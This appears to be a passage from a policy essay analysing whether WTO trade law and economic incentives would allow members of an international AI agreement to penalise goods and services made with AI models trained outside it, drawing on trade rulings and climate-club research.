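Trager and colleagues conclude that controls on "AI products and precursors" are "prima facie" compatible with trade law, meaning lawful at first sight. That is a reasonable starting point for the robot, and perhaps for chips if the security exception applies. A ban on the car, however, should be presumed incompatible. It would probably break Article I or III, or Article XI if it applied only to imports, and members would then have to justify it. In their legal appendix, Trager and colleagues go almost directly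 to the exceptions without considering whether the products are "like" products.

The appendix covers production methods in one sentence, which states that restrictions under the exceptions would usually apply to a final product but can "arguably" extend to how producers made it. The footnote cites one book chapter. The shrimp rulings would have supported the argument better, but citing them would also have shown the conditions it must meet. Trager and colleagues explain the necessity test fairly carefully but never apply the exceptions' opening clause, which several of the best-known measures failed to satisfy.

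They expect the controls to pass the necessity test "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI". Members could point to training runs that were prevented as evidence that a ban on chips is effective, but the effectiveness of a ban on cars is the main question in dispute.

Trager and colleagues make a better argument about standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favors rules that follow international standards, and the proposed organization could write those standards. But in *US–Tuna II* the Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the body that wrote it is open to all WTO members on equal terms. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start the AI agreement and admit others later. If the founders could choose whom to admit, the organization's standards would not count as international.

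### National security

Article XXI allows a WTO member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each country can decide for itself whether this exception applies. If that is correct, a member could ban the car by invoking security.

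Panels have disagreed. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods passing through Russia to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, given the conflict between the two countries, and ruled for Russia. A government has considerable freedom to define its security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to them. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more fully the government must explain those interests.

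In December 2022 several panels rejected the American defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum. The United States had cited excess production capacity around the world, but the panels did not consider this grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed, so the rulings never took effect. It has also refused to accept a ruling against its requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". According to World Trade Scanner's *China Requests for WTO Panel to Examine EU Battery Electric Vehicle Duties*, Hong Kong accused the United States of presuming that it alone could interpret national security matters.

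If a non-member were about to train a model that many governments considered catastrophic, and governments were threatening each other, members might well persuade a panel that an emergency existed. They would have more trouble defending a customs rule that they intended to keep for decades. They would also have to show how a product such as a car battery relates to their security. That would be easier if sales of the car financed the dangerous training, and harder if the carmaker had only downloaded an old model.

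GATT Article XXI(c) also allows countries to take action under their United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to stop buying goods made with AI trained outside the agreement, they could comply without breaking GATT. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order, and any of them that stayed outside the agreement would have good reason to veto it.

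### Would a tax be safer?

The *Superfund* ruling suggests that members would be safer taxing the use of models trained outside the agreement than banning goods made with them. They could tax their own manufacturers for using such a model and charge importers the same amount on goods made with it. The tax would then treat domestic and foreign goods equally, whatever its purpose.

Porterfield explains that trade law limits how far the authority could rely on estimates. If an importer supplied too little information, the American law set a tax of 5 percent of the product's value, unless the Treasury set an amount based on the predominant way of making the product. The panel accepted an estimate based on the predominant method, but indicated that the flat 5 percent would be unlawful if it exceeded the tax on the like domestic product. In a 2008 case about Indian duties on alcohol and other imports,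 the Appellate Body similarly held that India could not average its internal taxes if that meant charging imports more than like domestic goods. A high default meant to push exporters to disclose their AI use would therefore be hard to defend as an ordinary border tax.

GATT's Article II allows a charge equivalent to an internal tax on "an article from which the imported product has been manufactured". That describes a chemical feedstock, but it is a poor fit for an AI model that suggested a battery design. Porterfield argues that governments can adjust carbon taxes at the border without using GATT's exceptions, partly because the WTO's subsidies agreement lists energy, fuels, oil and catalysts among the inputs consumed in production. AI is not on that list. McLure thought the law was uncertain even for carbon, and called it a riddle in his paper's subtitle.

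Members would also have to tax their own firms for using outside-trained models. If they prohibited that use instead, their firms would pay no tax for importers to match. Members would have to choose between a domestic prohibition, which makes an import ban easier to defend, and a domestic tax, which makes an import tax easier to defend.

### A WTO member that never joined

Countries that sign an AI agreement could promise not to bring WTO complaints against one another over it. That promise would not bind a country that did not sign, because under general international law a treaty creates obligations only for states that consent to it.

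The Montreal Protocol raised the same problem, since its trade bans applied to countries that had not joined. A WTO member outside the Protocol could have argued that the bans broke Articles I and XI. The OECD review of 1997 found several points in the parties' favor. The Protocol reflected an international consensus and rested on scientific and technical assessments, and the trade bans were only one part of a wider policy. The bans also did not apply to non-parties that complied with the Protocol's rules, so they did not discriminate purely by membership. A panel might have presumed that the bans were necessary, though the complainant could have tried to rebut that presumption.

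No panel ever ruled on the bans, because no one brought a case. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, more than the WTO, and the 24 countries outside it had only about 120 million people in total. None was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. The bans also never covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, so the OECD considered the legal question about production methods irrelevant. The Protocol therefore shows that trade bans can survive politically when almost every country has joined. But it produced no ruling that members could use to defend a ban on the car, and it provides little evidence that a ban would survive if the outsider were as large as China or the United States.

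A later panel made the legal position less favorable. In 2006 the EU defended its delays in approving genetically modified crops by citing a treaty on such organisms, which the United States, one of the complainants, had not joined. The panel held that it had to take another treaty into account in interpreting WTO rules only if all WTO members were bound by it. An AI agreement that even one WTO member had not joined would not meet that standard. It could still serve as evidence, as environmental treaties did in the shrimp case, that many governments considered the danger real and had tried to negotiate. It might also supply the technical findings a panel would need.

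Members could instead ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 the WTO granted one to countries in the Kimberley Process, which bar trade in rough diamonds with countries outside their certification scheme to keep the stones from funding rebel armies. A rough diamond, like the car's battery, does not readily show the part of its history that matters to the ban. The waiver legally protects the scheme's members against countries outside it, and members of an AI agreement would want the same protection. Formally, three quarters of WTO members can approve a waiver, but they normally decide by consensus. Few governments wanted to defend trade in conflict diamonds, but a large exporter could object to an AI waiver if it expected the ban to hurt its industries.

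### What a ruling is worth

Even a clear victory for the non-member might change little. Normally a panel rules first, the losing side can appeal, and the WTO adopts the final report unless every member opposes it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to restrict the loser's trade by an equivalent amount. The loser pays no damages for past harm. In the long dispute over tuna labels, an arbitrator allowed Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year.

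The WTO's appeal stage has not worked since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 WTO members (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments never accepted. Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025). According to Lari-Williams, the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026 reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote" (*The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, 2026).

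A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a tribunal with no judges, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The EU did the same after Indonesia won a ruling on steel duties (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025).

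Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The EU and China take part, but the United States does not. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, urged Indonesia to join in October (Juwita 2026, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*). If China stayed outside the AI agreement and the EU banned AI-designed Chinese cars, China could probably get a final ruling against the EU. If the United States stayed outside instead, the EU could appeal a defeat and leave the case unresolved.

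IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past rulings as authoritative, even though the body now has no judges. The shrimp and seal cases would therefore probably shape a ruling on AI. A government that wanted to be seen to follow trade rules might also comply with a panel report it could have blocked by appealing.

A large non-member could impose duties in response without waiting for a WTO ruling. The United States can do so after an investigation of its own, and Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reports that it opened one into the EU's carbon charge in October. Brazil is contesting two American duties of this kind. One is an extra 12.5 percent on Brazilian products, with some exemptions, imposed after an investigation into forced labor. At the November meeting the United States opposed Brazil's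 first request for a panel, which can delay a case but not stop it. Members that banned the car might face similar duties long before any panel ruled on whether the ban was legal.

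## Could the penalty reach services and digital products?

To penalize most services and digital products, members would have to act inside their own countries, under trade rules that differ from those for goods. For example, an accounting firm in a non-member country might keep the books and audit the accounts of companies in a member country. Its staff use a model trained outside the agreement to sort invoices and draft reports, check the results, and email them to the clients. Customs officers could stop a car with an AI-designed battery, but they never see the firm's reports, or most of the software, translations and engineering drawings sent from abroad.

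### What countries have promised on services

The *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* (1994) binds every WTO member. It covers government measures on the "purchase, payment or use" of a service, according to *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), an introduction by WTO staff. GATS would therefore apply to a penalty on the firm's clients as well as to one on the firm.

GATT requires a country to treat all imported goods as well as like domestic ones, but GATS lets it choose which services to open. Each WTO member lists those services, and how foreigners may supply them, in a schedule of commitments. The firm's emailed reports are cross-border supply, while an office in the member country would be a commercial presence. For a listed service, a WTO member may not cap the number of suppliers or the amount of business (market access) or treat foreign suppliers worse than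 its own (national treatment), unless its schedule reserves the right to. If the member country has listed remote bookkeeping without limits but promised nothing on remote auditing, it could bar foreign firms from auditing remotely without breaking either duty.

A country could not easily shut out only the auditors from countries outside the AI agreement. Most-favored-nation treatment, the duty to treat all WTO members equally, applies to every service, whether or not the country listed it in its WTO commitments. Countries could register exemptions only when they joined, so they can't simply add one now for AI.

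Both equal-treatment duties protect only "like services and service suppliers". Suppose two firms could keep a client's books equally well for the same price, but only one uses an outside-trained model. No WTO ruling has dealt with such a difference, and *WTO Appellate Body Report in Argentina* finds surprisingly little case law on these duties. GATT compares only products, whereas GATS also compares suppliers, so a firm's working methods might matter more than a factory's do in the dispute over production methods that leave no trace in the product. But the test is still how closely the two firms compete, and clients who can't tell their work apart will treat them as competitors.

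The nearest case is *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016), which concerned tax secrecy. Argentina imposed worse terms, mostly on services from countries that did not share tax information with it, and Panama complained. A WTO panel found the services of "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" countries to be "like" because the difference in treatment was due to origin. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because a complainant can skip comparing the services themselves only if a measure distinguishes exclusively by origin, and the panel had found that whether Argentina classed a country as cooperative also depended on that country's regulations. According to White & Case's *WTO Appellate Body Report* (2016), the Appellate Body took no view on whether the services were in fact "like".

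Trager and colleagues' proposed certificate for countries would divide the world in much the same way. Members could argue that it distinguishes firms by their country's AI oversight rather than by nationality, and a complainant would then have to prove that certified and uncertified firms compete. Delimatsis and Hoekman, in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, complain that the ruling makes further litigation more likely because it lets likeness depend on a country's regulations.

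Argentina also weakened its case by moving Panama to the cooperative list after the dispute began, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange tax information and were not negotiating one. Members that certified a friendly country for diplomatic reasons would invite the same criticism. If members accept one country's licenses or certificates for service suppliers, Article VII of GATS also requires them to give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their own licenses or certificates deserve recognition.

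If the penalty broke one of these duties, members could invoke exceptions for health, public morals and security that resemble GATT's. GATS also has an exception for public order, but it applies only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A dangerous training run might pose such a threat, but a penalty on bookkeeping would be as hard to link to that danger as a ban on the car.

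### A ban on remote betting

In 2003, Antigua and Barbuda, home to many online betting companies, challenged three American federal laws that banned remote gambling. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in its schedule of services commitments, with no limits on cross-border supply, but argued that it had never meant to include gambling. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO Appellate Body held that the commitment covered gambling.

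The United States also argued that the market-access rule forbids numerical quotas, and that a ban is not one. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that a complete ban on remote supply of a listed service amounts to a quota of zero. By the same reasoning, our hypothetical member country would break its promise if it barred all remote bookkeeping from non-members.

A rule that let the firm keep operating once it changed models is harder to classify. It limits how firms work rather than their number, and the ruling did not draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative measures. If the rule counted as qualitative, looser duties on licensing and technical standards would apply. For listed services, such standards should not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality, and where a developer trained a model has little to do with the quality of the bookkeeping.

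The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and rejected the panel's view that the United States should first have consulted Antigua. But the defense failed because the Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, so the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies. Members would have the same problem if they let their own accountants keep using an old model trained outside the agreement.

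Instead of repealing its laws, the United States began in 2007 to withdraw its commitment on gambling. GATS allows this if the country compensates the trading partners that lose from the withdrawal. WTO arbitrators authorized Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Members of an AI agreement could also withdraw their commitments, preferably before imposing the penalty. That would free them from the market-access and national-treatment duties, but they would still have to treat other WTO members equally.

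### Customs duties on data

Members of the agreement might prefer to charge a customs duty on digital products made with models trained outside it. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, but they never agreed on what the promise covered. Some developing countries thought it applied only to the signal and left them free to charge duties on the content sent, such as films and software. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, describes the promise as soft law because no country could bring a WTO case over a breach.

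The promise expired in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to renew it. The United States wanted an extension of nearly five years, while Brazil and Turkey wanted two. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), USTR blamed those two countries for blocking a deal that the other 164 had accepted. Turkey dropped its objection to a temporary extension in May, but an October meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

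Since then, a coalition of 23 WTO members, including the United States, has promised not to charge such duties on one another's transmissions. A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce would make the ban permanent among its 67 participants. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target date for bringing it into force. Both texts cover the content of a transmission as well as the signal. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that other countries are blocking the agreement's addition to WTO rules, and that the United States criticized the director-general for agreeing to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the ratifications.

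A member of the AI agreement that has made none of these promises can now charge a duty on digital products without breaking a WTO-wide pledge, while a member that has made one can charge the duty only on products from countries outside the group. Several governments have also promised the United States, in bilateral tariff deals, never to charge it, which would protect American digital exports if the United States stayed outside the AI agreement. Jose warns that the 23-country statement and some of the American deals may lack the usual public-policy exceptions, so a government could not easily escape those commitments by citing AI safety.

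In any case, it is unclear how officials would collect a duty on digital products. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff heading for software and other intangible goods, and it set the rate at zero. Jose notes that officials would have to identify the product, value it, decide when it was imported and determine where it came from. African countries have begun work on the question of origin in a digital trade protocol that exempts digital products from duty only if they originate in a participating country. An AI agreement would need a rule based on where the model was trained, which may be unknown even when the country of the accounting firm using it is known.

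The expired promise never stopped governments from banning a digital service or taxing its domestic use, so its expiry matters only if members choose a customs duty as the penalty.

### Source code and training records

Before admitting a model, a member's regulator would want proof of how the developer trained it, but two trade agreements limit what governments can demand from software companies. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, an agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, forbids a government to require access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by someone from another country in the agreement. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, extends this ban to algorithms expressed in that source code. An algorithm, under the USMCA, is a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

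The CPTPP and USMCA clauses have different exceptions. The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also lets governments require changes to source code so that software complies with the law. The USMCA clause has no mass-market limit, but it lets regulators and courts demand code or algorithms for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided they keep it confidential. Neither agreement's digital trade chapter covers government procurement, and both agreements incorporate the GATS exceptions for health and public morals.

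Most of the evidence for a certificate of compliant training, such as the license and the training logs, is not source code. Weights are numbers, not instructions that a programmer wrote, though no tribunal has ruled on whether the source-code clauses protect them. The program that ran the training is source code, and an inspector might want to read it to check that the logs are genuine. Under the USMCA, a regulator could probably ask for it while investigating a particular developer, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before selling a model would be much riskier. Under the CPTPP, even a request made during an investigation would be harder to justify if the model was mass-market software.

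The clauses also protect only companies from countries that have signed the same agreement, so a Chinese developer could not invoke either. An American developer could invoke the USMCA against Canada but not the CPTPP against Japan, because the United States never joined the CPTPP. Since the clauses concern access to code, a member could still ask the accounting firm which model it used.

### An import that is not an "article"

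Domestic law may be a greater obstacle than trade agreements. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can block imported "articles" that infringe American patents. ClearCorrect, which makes clear plastic tooth aligners, sent scans of patients' teeth from the United States to its affiliate in Pakistan. The affiliate planned each stage of tooth movement and sent back digital models, which ClearCorrect used to print physical models in the United States and mold the aligners over them. A competitor, Align Technology, claimed that this infringed its patents, and the commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models.

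In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit overturned the order by two votes to one. The majority concluded that "articles" are material things, relying on dictionaries from when Congress wrote the law and on the rest of the statute. Under the law's main remedy, customs officers exclude goods at the border, which they cannot do to a file sent over the internet. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to reach every kind of unfair import and that the law should keep up with technology.

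An American penalty modeled on this power would cover an imported battery but not a battery design emailed from abroad. A company could buy the design from a foreign office and make the product at home, as it could under patent law after *Bayer*. Members would have to check whether their import laws contain similar gaps, and state explicitly that the penalty covers data and services.

### Enforcement away from the border

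The most direct step would be to require a license to sell an AI model to customers in a member country, and to refuse one if the developer trained the model outside the rules. The license could require a local representative whom the regulator can fine. Auditors and architects often need a license already, so licensing authorities could also make them promise not to use such models. For services in the country's GATS schedule, the authorities would have to apply these conditions impartially and decide on applications within a reasonable time.

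App stores and cloud companies could refuse to distribute or run listed models. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from local app stores while the company dealt with concerns about user data. This stopped new downloads from those stores, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. A cloud company can remove a model from its own catalog, but it usually doesn't look at what customers run on the machines they rent.

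Banks and card networks could refuse payments to listed developers. The United States tried this against online gambling in 2006, when Congress prohibited betting companies from accepting payments for unlawful bets and required payment companies to have procedures for blocking them. PartyGaming, then one of the largest online poker companies, stopped serving Americans. Prosecutors later accused other poker companies of disguising payments as purchases of jewelry and golf balls. Blocking payments would raise another legal problem under GATS, which forbids restrictions on international payments for services that a country has promised to admit.

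Governments could also refuse to buy services from companies that use models trained outside the agreement. GATS exempts services bought for government purposes from its market-access and equal-treatment duties, but a separate WTO procurement agreement binds some countries, including the United States and EU members but not China. The ban on DeepSeek models in defense contracts shows that a government can impose such a condition on its own.

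Finally, members could put the duty on the business customer. In the EU and many other places, a company that buys services from abroad already calculates the value-added tax on them and reports it to its own tax office. Members could also require the company to obtain an attestation about the supplier's models and to pay a surcharge if it had none. Some of Argentina's measures worked through domestic payers in a similar way, including a withholding tax on payments (Carlson 2016, *Argentina*). *US–Gambling* left some legal room for this approach, because the panel held that bans aimed at customers did not break the market-access rule and the Appellate Body did not decide the point. The equal-treatment duties would still apply.

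| Enforcement point | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of providers | Developers that sell models in the member country; licensed professions | Foreign users in unlicensed trades, such as many bookkeepers; free open-weight models |
| Cloud hosts and app stores | Companies that use a hosted copy; new users of an app | Companies that run the model on their own computers |
| Payment services | Subscriptions to listed developers | Free downloads; suppliers that are not on a list |
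| Public procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Companies that sell only to private clients |
| Duty on the business customer | Foreign suppliers of any company in the member country | Sales to households; suppliers that lie |

### What happens to the accounting firm

Suppose a client pays an accounting firm $60,000 a year for bookkeeping and $40,000 for an audit, and the firm runs an open-weight model trained outside the agreement on its own server. The model's developer sells nothing in the member country, so licensing developers would not affect the firm. No cloud company or app store is involved, and the client's bank sees an ordinary payment to an accountant. A government agency could refuse to sign the contract, but this client is a private company. An auditor's license could carry a condition about models, but that condition would not cover the $60,000 of bookkeeping.

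A surcharge on the client also affects the firm. If the surcharge is 10 percent and the firm cannot sign the attestation, the client owes $10,000 on a $100,000 contract. The firm would have to lower its price by up to $10,000 to keep the client. If switching to a permitted model would raise the firm's costs on the contract by $3,000, it will probably switch. If switching would cost $13,000, the firm does better to lower its price and keep its current model.

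An accounting firm could also lie about which AI model it used. Suppose a firm caught lying would lose $100,000 in profit from all its clients in member countries. If switching to a compliant model costs $3,000, lying pays unless the chance of being caught exceeds 3 percent. If switching costs $13,000, paying the $10,000 surcharge is cheaper than switching, and lying pays unless the chance exceeds 10 percent. The actual chance may be below even 3 percent, because the model runs on a private server and accountants have edited everything the client receives.

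Whether the surcharge is legal depends on who else pays it. If it applied only to firms from non-member countries, those firms could claim that it denied them most-favored-nation treatment on both services. It could also breach the country's national-treatment duty on bookkeeping, which the country has listed in its schedule. Members would be safer charging the same surcharge on all accountants who use an outside-trained model, including domestic ones. But every company would then need an attestation from its local accountant too.

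The firm might also sell through an intermediary. A local accounting practice could take over the contract, send the client's invoices abroad and return the finished books under its own name. The practice is also a business customer, so the duty would apply to its purchases, and it would have to ask the firm for an attestation or pay the surcharge. If the practice were in another country, it would have to vouch for the firm in its own attestation to the client, even though it may never have run the model.

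## Would the penalty bring outsiders in, and at what cost?

A firm weighs the cost of switching away from an outside-trained model against the penalty on its own sales. A government deciding whether to join the agreement weighs the cost of following the rules against what its whole economy loses by staying out, which depends on how much of its trade the penalty covers. The main alternative to an output penalty is a uniform tariff, which charges the same percentage on everything a non-member sells to members, regardless of which models its firms used.

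### $5 billion or $50 billion

Each year, an output penalty costs a non-member roughly its exports to members × the share made with an outside-trained model × the chance of detection × the penalty rate. Suppose a non-member exports $500 billion a year to members, 20 percent of it is made with such a model, customs detects half of that, and the duty is 10 percent. The penalty then costs it $5 billion a year.

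A uniform tariff leaves out the two middle terms, so at the same 10 percent rate it costs $50 billion. The output penalty costs only as much as a uniform tariff of 1 percent, and members would have to raise its rate to 100 percent to match the 10 percent tariff. Assuming that customs detects half is also optimistic for physical goods, since no test of a car battery reveals which AI model was used to produce it. If customs detected 5 percent, the output penalty would cost $500 million.

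The two penalties also put pressure on different parties. Under the output penalty, an exporter that uses the model expects to pay 5 percent of its sale price, and will switch to another model if using this one is worth less than that. Under a uniform tariff, the exporter has no reason to switch because it pays 10 percent whichever model it uses, and only its government can end the tariff, by joining the agreement. But if every exporter switches, the output penalty costs the country no more than the expense of switching, and its government can go on training models for use at home.

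The non-member's loss differs from the duty counted in these sums. If exporters cut their prices to absorb 40 percent of the $5 billion, they lose $2 billion, and buyers in member countries pay the other $3 billion to their own governments. Exporters that can sell elsewhere at nearly the same price will absorb less.

Under a ban, customs would turn away the $50 billion of goods it detected. Exporters would lose $7.5 billion if they could resell the goods elsewhere for 15 percent less, and far more if nobody else wanted them. But a heavier penalty does not always work better. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modeled an embargo on countries that stay out of an environmental treaty. The embargo stabilized the treaty in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly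 on how much the countries differed.

Even a uniform tariff needs some detection, because exporters can send goods through a third country and change the paperwork. In August 2026 the White House accused dozens of countries of helping Chinese goods avoid American tariffs in this way. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) cites the supply-chain firm Exiger's mid-range estimate of $75 billion in illegal rerouting. According to International Trade Insights (2026), the White House report acknowledges that some of the shift in trade reflects real changes in where companies invest and produce. If a tenth of the $500 billion escaped the tariff through rerouting, the tariff would still cost $45 billion.

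### Why Nordhaus preferred the blunt tariff

Economists have studied a similar choice for climate treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country would rather free-ride, leaving the cuts to others. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that willing countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that refuse.

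Nordhaus considered charging imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, which is the closest climate equivalent of an output penalty. He rejected it as complicated, narrow and unlikely to persuade anyone to join. Coal-fired power stations were a major source of American emissions, for example, but the United States exported less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would hardly have affected them. A country that stays out harms others through all its emissions, and Nordhaus wanted a penalty that reflected this. The same argument applies to AI. A model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, and exported goods made with its help, such as batteries, carry very little of that danger.

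Nordhaus tested the club in a model of 15 regions, using 2011 data. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, all other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 percent tariff. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference is harm it avoids by joining. The other $36.7 billion is what it gains by charging the tariff to countries still outside.

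A large importer can gain from a tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. This gain makes the threat of a penalty more believable, since members profit by carrying it out. But the gain is smaller when the penalty covers less trade. Nordhaus did not model a penalty a tenth as heavy, like the $5 billion one. If its effects were also a tenth as large, they would come to about $5.2 billion. That is less than the $8.2 billion cost of joining, so the United States would stay out.

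Across 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, no region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices up to $25, nearly every region joined with a tariff of 2 or 3 percent. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5 percent, and at $100 even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. Stricter rules make joining more expensive but don't change what the tariff costs those outside. A modest penalty might therefore be enough to bring countries into an AI agreement that requires licenses and safety tests, but it would do little to bring them into one that strictly caps training.

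These results depend on some convenient assumptions. Nordhaus assumes that governments care only about national income and that countries outside the club do not retaliate. In his model, countries have already agreed to amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. He also assumes that climate damage rises steadily with emissions, and notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems. AI may have such a threshold. If a single training run could cause a disaster, an agreement that brings in 14 regions out of 15 may achieve very little.

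### Border taxes against clubs

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared the two approaches in a more detailed model, with 19 countries and regions, 18 industries, and the possibility of retaliation by countries outside the club. They calculated the best possible version of each policy, so their results show roughly the most each could achieve.

Carbon border taxes did very little to cut emissions. If every government first set the domestic carbon tax that suited it best, adding the best border taxes cut global emissions by a further 1.3 percent. Full cooperation would have cut them by 37.6 percent from the same starting point, so the border taxes achieved about 3.4 percent of the possible reduction.

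A climate club did much better, though how much better depended on who founded it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the European Union as the only founder, that price was $36 a ton, and global emissions fell by 13.4 percent. Adding the United States raised the price to $53 and the reduction to 18.6 percent. With China as well, the price reached $89 and emissions fell by 28 percent, about two thirds of the 41 percent that ideal carbon taxes would achieve. The threatened penalties, typically around 17 percent with import and export taxes combined, were much heavier than those of Nordhaus, but no country had to pay them because every country joined.

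Three weaknesses limited the effect of the border taxes. They charged each firm for the average emissions of its industry and country, so a firm that cut its own emissions paid no less. An output penalty that relied on default values would have the same flaw. Border taxes also don't cover what a country makes and uses at home, and an output penalty wouldn't cover AI used in a non-member's army, hospitals and domestic software. Finally, the taxes reduced demand for fossil fuels, which made fuel cheaper and encouraged countries without a carbon tax to burn more. A developer that lost its exporting customers could likewise cut its prices for everyone else.

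The 3.4 percent is still a poor forecast for AI. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour set the border taxes partly to match the damage from carbon, and countries could not end the taxes by joining an agreement. Members of an AI agreement could set an output penalty far above any estimate of the damage, and would lift it once a country adopted their rules. The penalty would then work partly as a club penalty, but the small amount of trade it reaches would still limit its effect.

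### Retaliation and the tipping point

Penalties can also fail because each country waits for the others to join. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions may secure full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. With every country in the treaty, trade continues without restrictions because there is no outsider to punish.

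Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, since fear of retaliation is what keeps governments from imposing tariffs. They show that once retaliation is possible, either a country is better off staying out whatever the others do, or it is better off joining only after enough others have.

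Suppose there are 11 identical countries, and a tariff war between any two costs each of them $5 billion a year. Staying out is worth $20 billion a year to each country, after subtracting the value of the safety it would have gained from its own restraint. A country that joins faces tariff wars with every country still outside, and a country that stays out faces them with every member. If seven of the other ten have joined, joining means three wars, which cost $15 billion. Staying out means seven wars, which cost $35 billion, or $15 billion after subtracting the $20 billion gain. Seven is therefore the tipping point, and joining is clearly better once eight others have joined.

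Now suppose staying out is worth $60 billion. Even if all ten others have joined, the last country would lose only $50 billion in tariff wars, so it stays out. Every country reasons the same way, and the agreement never forms.

In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups vote on whether to link trade to a shared benefit. When one vote was enough to impose the link on everybody, groups tried linking more often but were less likely to coordinate. When the link required a majority large enough to reach the tipping point, groups tried it less often, succeeded more often, and did better overall. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), adds that the majority had to be committed to its decision as well as in favor of it.

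In a world like the example, the one-fifth threshold in Conjecture and ControlAI's middle-power plan would be far below the tipping point, and the plan's first members would suffer more from the tariff wars than the countries they were trying to recruit. Real countries differ in size, so the largest matter more. A study of climate coalitions summarized by Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, found that coalitions were unlikely to last unless they included both the United States and Europe, whose imports make the threat of trade penalties serious.

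A heavier penalty makes staying outside the agreement more expensive but may also be less credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that threats usually lose credibility as they become more severe, because carrying them out hurts the countries that made them. He thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade bans were credible because its parties would have gained from enforcing them, since the bans would have stopped factories from moving to countries outside the protocol. An output penalty would have some of this advantage, because members' manufacturers would want protection from rivals that used a more capable model and would press their governments to enforce the penalty.

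### When the prize is not commercial

A well-targeted trade threat can change policy even in the United States. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that the WTO had ruled illegal. President George W. Bush, who faced an election the next year, lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But a government that expects AI to decide its next war will value staying outside an agreement much more than the United States valued tariffs that protected one industry, and it may subsidize a developer that loses its foreign customers.

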